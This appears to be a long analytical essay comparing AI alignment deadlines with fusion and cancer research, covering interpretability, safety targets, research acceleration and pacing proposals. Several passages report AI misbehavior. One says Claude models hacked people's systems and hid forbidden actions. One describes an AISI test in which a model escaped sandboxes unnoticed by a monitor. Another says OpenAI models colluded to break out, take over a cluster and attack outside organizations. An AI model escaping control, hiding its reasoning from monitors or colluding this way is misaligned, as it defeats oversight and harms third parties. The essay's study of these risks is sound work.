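This is another target, and it is harder to check than it looks. To know that a method detects most problems, researchers need to know how many problems there are, including the ones nobody has found. They can partly test a method by planting flaws. If one team trains 20 models, each with a hidden flaw, and another team finds 18 of the flaws, the method has detected 90% of the planted flaws. But flaws that arise by accident in training may be harder to find than those somebody thought to plant. It is also unclear whether "by 2027" means by the start or the end of the year.

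On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it was now concentrating on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. One reason for the change is that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, including hacking real people's systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. The team also worries that models increasingly think without writing their thoughts down, so it is developing monitors that read a model's internal activity.

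The change is still consistent with Amodei's target, which was a way to detect problems. A monitor might catch a model lying without anyone understanding the whole network, and monitors may even be the quicker route. However, Lindsey reports, four weeks before 2027, that the team's tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense. The target looks out of reach if it meant the start of 2027 and doubtful if it meant the end.

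Google DeepMind's researchers had reached a similar view a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven colleagues describe how their team gave up its ambition to reverse-engineer models and turned to solving particular safety problems, using experiments to measure progress. Two of the leading teams have given up the same ambition, which suggests that the work was harder than they had hoped.

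Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disagrees. He argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they came to think that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, a view based partly on a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons even in very large models, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, the two teams may have given up too early, though knowing what each neuron responds to is still a long way from knowing when a model will deceive its users.

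### Anthropic's smaller dates

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing a list of safety goals with target dates, most of them less than a year away. In its safety policy, Anthropic describes these goals as "ambitious, yet achievable".

The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's targets are only "public goals", not commitments. But Anthropic keeps old versions of each goal online, with the reasons for every change, so outsiders can see which dates moved.

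One goal was to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the people who submit jailbreaks to Anthropic for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the system met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. The company compared the two on eight questions about biological weapons, each tested against three generations of safeguards, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied it in the other. It took a day or two, while people had taken weeks or months. The measure is easy to understand, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and has not yet published the details.

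Anthropic's alignment goal, due October 1, was to assess its models' behavior systematically, with help from interpretability, and to check a sample of its training data against Claude's Constitution, the public document that describes how Claude should behave. The company retired the goal on October 19 while it considers which alignment goals are most useful. It had done much of the work, but it had tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped checking the training data routinely, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

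That result could mean that the data are fine, or that the check is weak, since it looked only for conflicts that Claude itself can detect. Nobody has an independent measurement that would show which is true. The jailbreak hunters had a clear one, which was whether a jailbreak got past the safeguards.

Most of the other goals in the archive finished within about a week of their dates. The main exception was a study of extreme security measures, whose first phase Anthropic postponed from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted the staff for more urgent security work.

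### Automated researchers by 2026 and 2028

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced two more targets: an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might fail completely to meet them.

OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan was to build an automated alignment researcher first and have it do much of the remaining work, all by July 2027. Under the second of the newer targets, a true automated researcher would arrive eight months after that work was supposed to be finished. A system that does only alignment research might come sooner, but alignment is not obviously easier to automate than other subjects.

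The first date has passed, and outsiders would struggle to say whether OpenAI met it, because Altman set no test for what counted as an intern. Human interns range from people who need constant help to people who write publishable papers. AI was certainly contributing to research by then. The best outside evidence from those months comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which found that AI was probably responsible for most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic.

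| Set by | Goal | Due | Kind of statement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Solve the core challenges of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | Target, with promised resources | Ask whether researchers are convinced |
| Amodei, 2025 | Reliably detect most model problems | 2027 | Target | Planted flaws give a partial answer |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Target | No test announced |
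| OpenAI, 2025 | True automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target | No test announced |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Systematic alignment assessments and data checks | October 1, 2026; retired | Target, mostly with "moderate confidence" | Read Anthropic's own reports |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Automated jailbreak finder that matches people | January 1, 2027; met early | Target, with "moderate confidence" | Count wins against human entries |

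The people who set these dates also run the research, so the dates are not slogans like the cure for cancer by 1976. But none of them belongs to a conditional plan like the fusion plan of 1976. Superalignment comes closest to such a plan because OpenAI committed resources to it, but the company never published what a faster or slower schedule would cost or which results each step needed.

### How big is the field?

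Nobody has a reliable total for spending on alignment research, because AI companies do most of the expensive work and don't report its cost separately. The public figures are small. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers that the UK AI Security Institute created, and described the fund as one of the largest of its kind. The National Cancer Institute's budget for fiscal 2026 is almost a thousand times that grant. Private fusion companies raised an average of about twice the grant per day in the first eight months of 2026.

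Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. His figure is uncertain because outsiders can't easily tell which company employees do safety work. It also includes safety work other than alignment. The field has probably grown since.

If each of those 600 people costs between $300,000 and $1 million a year in pay and computing, the total is $180 million to $600 million a year. Even the top of that range is less than the average annual budget for American magnetic fusion research between 1978 and 1998, adjusted for inflation, and about a twelfth of the National Cancer Institute's budget. Computing is the largest uncertainty, because a company that gave alignment researchers even a few percent of its processors could spend more on them than this whole estimate. Only the companies know whether any of them does this.

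### Twice as fast at Anthropic

Fusion and cancer researchers could miss a date and keep working, but alignment researchers have to be ready for AI systems that may be arriving faster. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "now everything is happening faster".

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much faster the company was improving its models than before. They studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions.

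The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

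Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively guesses AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that share implies it would be working about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

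If the estimate is right, a year now brings as much progress in capabilities as two years did before. A three-year alignment project that starts today would have to deal with models that would have taken six years to arrive at the old pace. The same AI systems could also speed up alignment research, as OpenAI was counting on in 2023. But METR measured progress mostly on tasks with clear answers, which much of alignment research lacks, so alignment research may speed up less than capabilities research.

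Anthropic's roadmap includes a similar race. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its safety goals by then. The 2027 date for this change in research is a forecast only of the earliest it could happen.

It may also be hard to tell when that point has arrived. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

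### Models that are harder to watch

Many AI systems write out their reasoning as they work, and developers often use a second AI system to read it and stop the first before it does harm. Reading this reasoning is one of the few ways to see what a model is planning. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. AISI had warned of this in May. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of these properties have weakened faster than they expected.

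The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model could solve only six-minute problems. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

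AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test shows what the model can do when told to escape, not how often it would try unprompted.

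Fusion physicists got better instruments, such as the laser used on T-3, as their plasmas got hotter, but alignment researchers risk losing one of their best, monitoring, as models improve. Other tools might replace it, but Anthropic's interpretability team does not yet trust them as a main defense. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

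## Which lessons carry over to alignment deadlines

Losing sight of what AI models are planning would matter less if alignment researchers were sure to finish in time. The histories of fusion and cancer research suggest that nobody should count on that. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Fusion and cancer research had money and political urgency.
2. Both missed their dates, for reasons that historians can identify.
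3. Alignment research shares those reasons.
4. A plan for advanced AI should therefore not depend on researchers solving alignment by a set date.

The conclusion can hold even if researchers will probably meet the date. If they have a 70% chance of finishing on time, a company that intends to go ahead regardless has a 30% chance of going ahead unprepared. But people discuss fusion and cancer because those programs ran late, so the two cases don't show how often research programs run late or how likely alignment research is to do so.

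The premise about money is only partly true. The cancer campaigners got most of what they asked for in the early 1970s, while American fusion researchers got 29% of the funding their reference plan called for. That shortfall is a warning to planners, because promised resources often don't arrive, as apparently happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

The other two premises depend on which causes of delay alignment research shares.

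| Cause of delay | Example | Does alignment research share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing science | Plasma confinement before 1969 | Yes, since nobody can list the steps to a solution |
| Slow tests | 13 years from NIF's completion to ignition | Often not, since many experiments take days |
| Missing money | US fusion after 1978 | Unclear, since companies don't publish their spending |
| Reliance on other people | Smokers who had to quit | Yes, since every leading developer has to use the methods |
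| Misleading measures | Cancer survival rates | Yes, and probably to a greater degree |

### Would a flood of money help?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has used the War on Cancer to argue against large-scale public funding for his field. In an online discussion, he wrote that he would prefer no funding to public funding. Someone asked how $100 billion a year could lead to less progress, arguing that 300 perfectly coordinated people would achieve far less against cancer than today's inefficient system does.

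Wentworth replied that politicians had spent heavily on cancer research without being able to judge the research. After looking at a chart of clinical trial success rates by area of medicine, he thought it plausible that a tenfold cut in cancer funding would only raise the success rate of cancer trials to that of other areas, and that patients would benefit about as much as before.

He was more worried about what the money does to a field's standards. He thought that a field's typical researchers, rather than its best, decide which ideas spread. If most of them do useless work, they will define success in ways that make their work look good and award grants on the same basis. He expected $100 billion to attract enough useless projects to make up more than 90% of alignment research. Cancer research still progressed because clinical trials eventually show whether a drug works. Alignment has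 no comparable ground truth, so he thought the damage would be worse.

Others in the discussion objected. One thought the problem came from the amount of money and the difficulty of the science, so private money would cause it too. Alignment was still smaller than linguistics, and AI safety grantmakers already relied on superficial signs of quality. Another pointed to machine learning, a huge field that still makes good progress, perhaps because experiments give clear results and the leading conferences reject most papers. A third credited France's success in mathematics to its many secure, publicly funded jobs. Someone replied that readers can check a mathematical proof, but the mathematics in an alignment paper can be valid and still have nothing to do with real AI systems.

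Wentworth's guess about a tenfold cut is hard to believe. Suppose 1,000 cancer trials produce 50 useful treatments, a success rate of 5%. If funders could pay for only 100 trials, patients would be as well off only if those trials produced all 50 useful treatments, a success rate of 50%. For the guess to be right, other areas of medicine would need ten times cancer's success rate, and funders would need to pick out nearly all the good ideas in advance.

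Wentworth's account of standards fits the Special Virus Cancer Program better, since its contractors helped decide who got contracts, but most cancer money went elsewhere. The virus program is a good argument against letting the recipients of money judge one another, but a weaker one against public money, especially as Wentworth was unsure whether a large sum would do net harm. He expected harm if the money also sped up AI capabilities. Otherwise, he was confident only that it would achieve less than a tenth of what simple multiplication would give.

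Wentworth's point about ground truth holds up best. *The Field of AI Alignment* illustrates it with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends months on how to get a model to reveal what it knows even when it could fool the people checking. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and leaves the field. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. He gets small results and more funding, so he stays. Neither has shown that their topic matters. Over time the field fills with people working on problems that yield results, whether or not those problems matter.

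That could happen in any field, and Wentworth doesn't try to prove in the essay that it has happened in alignment. He admits that most alignment researchers would disagree. Some alignment work does have good tests, such as whether a jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards. He answers that the dangerous problems are the ones without good tests, because people can usually deal with dangers they see coming. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* describes the most important gap, which is that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

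### Work that more people can't shorten

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks alignment researchers will run out of time before they run out of labor. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. He supposes that 900 of those years can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are for four problems that each take 25 years of continuous thought, however many people work on them.

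One person would need 1,000 years for all of this. The longest unbroken stretch of work is 25 years, or 2.5% of the total, so by the formula for serial work, adding people can make it at most 1/0.025 = 40 times as fast. If human-level AI is 26 years away, researchers can finish with a year to spare. If somebody brings it forward by two years, researchers will finish a year late, even if that person's research also completed all 900 years of the divisible work. Soares was arguing against people who justify making AI more capable by saying their work helps alignment even more.

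Soares thinks the slow part is finding the right concepts. Einstein needed years to develop general relativity, and fields often build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation replaces them. Soares has also observed that talented newcomers to alignment usually start a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. By contrast, he expects work based on observing current models to be easier to divide among researchers.

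The 25 years are an illustration, and nobody knows the real number. Fusion and cancer don't narrow it down much. Fusion research took 18 years to get from Spitzer's first design to the confirmation of T-3's results, and cancer research took 30 to show that an abnormal chromosome causes leukemia. But the bomb designers at Los Alamos made implosion work only about a year after giving up on the plutonium gun.

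Several people who replied to Soares doubted that alignment has to wait for a complete theory. One pointed out that his examples came from mathematics and theoretical physics, and that engineers had divided their work very successfully in wartime. Another replied that alignment wasn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to do it even in principle. A third thought practical methods might be enough if they always stayed ahead of the next model. Researchers would align each system well enough for it to help align a slightly more capable one. The third commenter added that this would probably require developers to agree not to build anything more powerful than they knew how to align.

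In *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, a post from around 2022, Chris van Merwijk imagined an even more concentrated effort. Governments and companies would recognize the danger only months or a few years before someone built human-level AI, then spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on a project with dozens of the best AI scientists. He doubted that even 40 of them, highly motivated and well funded, could solve the problem in a few years starting from what people knew then. He thought scientists first had to agree on what the problem was, and earlier research had to narrow the possible approaches to a few that a large team could develop.

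One commenter explained that the atomic bomb was easier to plan because physicists could estimate a date mainly from how much uranium-235 a bomb required and how fast they could separate it. If a bomb needs 60 kilograms and the factories produce 20 a year, it will take three years. Early estimates of the amount needed varied tenfold, which made the date very uncertain, but physicists knew what to measure to narrow it down. Alignment researchers don't know of similar measurements that would let them estimate a date.

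Van Merwijk's first condition is much closer to being met than when he wrote. The heads of the leading AI companies now discuss the danger openly, and some of their senior scientists are asking for ways to slow down. There has been less progress on the second condition. Researchers still disagree about which approach to develop, and two leading interpretability teams have recently changed theirs.

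### AI systems as alignment researchers

Alignment researchers have one large advantage over the fusion and cancer researchers, because they can often train a small model, change something and see the result within days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei compared studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

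AI systems can also do some of the research. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and let them propose and test ideas. In five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had about as long. This is impressive, but the comparison involved only two people, and the problem had a score that showed which ideas worked. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, though that doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more understanding.

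The table shows how AI labor might affect a hypothetical alignment project that would take today's researchers ten years, including three years of serial work.

| Available labor | Serial years | Other years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's researchers | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 10 times as much | 3 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 times as much | 3 | 0.07 | 3.07 |
| 10 times as much, and serial work goes twice as fast | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

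Suppose the systems that need the new methods are three years away. With ten times as much labor, the researchers finish more than eight months late, and even with 100 times as much, they finish nearly four weeks late. They finish in time only if AI also speeds up the serial work.

Whether AI can shorten the serial work depends on what that work consists of. If an AI thinks faster than a person, it can shorten years of thinking, which hiring more people can't do. This is a serious challenge to Soares's model, in which the long problems are mostly thinking. But AI can't do much to shorten the wait for a long training run, or for a more capable model on which researchers can test their methods. People will also need time to check the AI's research as long as they don't trust the system that produced it. If they skip the checks to save time, they are assuming that the system is aligned, which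 the research was supposed to establish.

### Partial measures

The US cancer death rate has fallen by a third without a general cure, largely because fewer people smoke. Alignment researchers might likewise avoid a lot of harm without solving the whole problem. Even without a theory of minds, developers can monitor their models, restrict what the models can access and protect them from theft.

The comparison with smoking is limited because each person who avoids lung cancer is a separate success. If an AI makes 20 independent attempts to escape, a monitor that stops 95% of attempts has a 64% chance of missing at least one. Over 100 attempts, that chance rises to more than 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). This may be acceptable when an escaped system can do little damage and engineers can shut it down, but not if one escape could be irreversible.

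So far, developers have been able to recover. In July 2026, according to Fist and Khan, several unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a sandbox and take over one of the company's computing clusters. They then attacked outside organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet. Partial measures are therefore useful mainly for gaining time, and they gain less of it as models become more capable.

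### Moving the deadline

A late fusion plant only delays a benefit, while a late alignment method may arrive after the systems it was meant to control. But AI progress sets the alignment deadline, so companies and governments can move it by slowing that progress, an option fusion researchers never had. In the hypothetical project above, postponing the more capable systems by nine months would help more than raising the labor from 10 to 100 times today's level.

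In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". thezvi counted 1,224 signatures the next day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signers included Amodei, Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Only about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind signed.

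The letter asked for the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) described its language as careful and slightly vague. Soares thought the letter played down the danger. He welcomed its admission that society might need more time, but saw little use in its call for security measures because he doesn't think people could contain an AI that keeps improving itself. The cautious wording probably attracted more signatures, but it left open when anyone should slow down and by how much.

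The signers asked for government help because each company fears that its competitors would overtake it if it slowed down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break antitrust law. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, treats this as a major obstacle.

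By September, Pachocki was writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Days later, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of his call, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Amodei thought even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

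His essay of November 30 proposed laws to bring this about. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He wants companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and let independent evaluators work inside their offices. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. According to the technology commentator Michael Parekh's summary, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), the government could also block the training or release of models whose capabilities had grown without matching gains in safety.

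Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter wait of 14 days. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), it has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. The company says the delay has helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

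Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. If it takes six more generations of models before people lose the ability to stop them, the waits add up to 84 days, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower end of what Amodei thought would make a large difference. Both totals overstate the delay, because companies could keep improving their systems with people and older models during each wait. However, Parekh points out that Anthropic's safety researchers can use a new model from the start, so each wait gives them a two-week head start.

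Häggström also thinks Anthropic should stop even if its competitors don't, because it has a duty not to risk destroying the world. Amodei answers that others, possibly authoritarian states, would build the technology anyway. Much of the disagreement is about what would happen after one company stopped. Stopping would gain little time if the others carried on at full speed, and the company would lose its influence over them. But it might gain a great deal if the decision shocked governments into acting. Nobody has tried it, so neither side has much evidence.

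Parekh reports Amodei's view that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Even if they all slowed down together, using up that lead would gain at most a year. An extra two years would require an agreement with China and a way to check that both sides were keeping to it. That is the last step in Amodei's September plan and probably the hardest.

Other critics distrust the people making the proposals. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* why the industry should be allowed to police itself, particularly when Anthropic, Amodei's company, was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Both are right that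 Anthropic has an interest in the rules. The November proposals partly address Karpf's objection by giving the government power to overrule the companies. Sacks's charge is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the law, but it doesn't show that waiting periods would fail.

Slowing down would also make people wait longer for any medicines and other benefits that AI might bring. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, note that a shortage of computing power or data could keep progress from accelerating much even if AI does most of the research. As of August 2026, an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up across the industry. Fist and Khan therefore want the government to prepare now and to set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous to continue. If a threshold were crossed,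 companies would move people and processors from that research to safety work and to applying existing AI. This plan suits the uncertainty better than slowing down immediately or waiting for proof, provided officials can build the ability to act before they need it.

### Planning for an unfinished solution

The missed dates in fusion and cancer research suggest several rules for anyone planning around alignment research.

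A deadline should state the conditions it depends on. For example, a laboratory might promise a monitor that catches 95% of planted escape attempts by June, provided that the team gets 5% of the company's processors and models still write out their reasoning. If June passes without such a monitor, outsiders can tell whether the team didn't get the processors, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, or the research was harder than expected. The fusion planners of 1976 stated their conditions reasonably well, though people who quote their dates tend to leave the conditions out.

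Planners should also set review points well before the date. Suppose a laboratory thinks its project has a 60% chance of being on track. Projects that are on track reach the first milestone 80% of the time, and the others reach it 30% of the time. If the team misses the milestone, the chance that the project is on track falls to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 30%.

A single early result has halved the chance, while the laboratory still has time to respond. But if researchers can pass the milestone by working on an easier problem, as Wentworth fears, the laboratory learns very little when they pass, so people outside the team should choose the test.

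Alternatives that are likely to fail for different reasons are also worth funding. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning all become useless if models stop writing it down, so three of them provide less protection than one of them and one tool that reads internal activity. An alternative also needs a budget that can survive a bad year, which the mirror machine at Livermore did not have. Some alternatives should require no discovery. A company can always keep a model off the internet, for example, or leave it switched off.

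The most important rule is to decide beforehand what happens if the work is unfinished at the deadline. By then, a company may have spent billions of dollars on a model and promised it to investors, and its managers will be tempted to relax the definition of success. Helion has done something similar with its fusion plant due in 2028. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a rule that leaves less room for this. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and whenever a model failed a set of tests, its developer would pause certain work. Other developers would then pause similar work while everyone investigated.

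Rules made in advance can be wrong too. A test designed in 2026 may miss the dangers of a model built in 2028, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Planners therefore need a way to change the rules, preferably one that makes tightening them easier than loosening them, and they should publish the reasons for every change.

Anthropic faces a decision of this kind in January 2027, when it must judge whether its safety work has progressed enough to start training its next model. It has set a review point and said what it will do if progress falls short, which is more than OpenAI did for July 2027. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is "satisfied". The review would be a better safeguard if Anthropic published the test before January and let METR or another outside evaluator decide whether it had passed.
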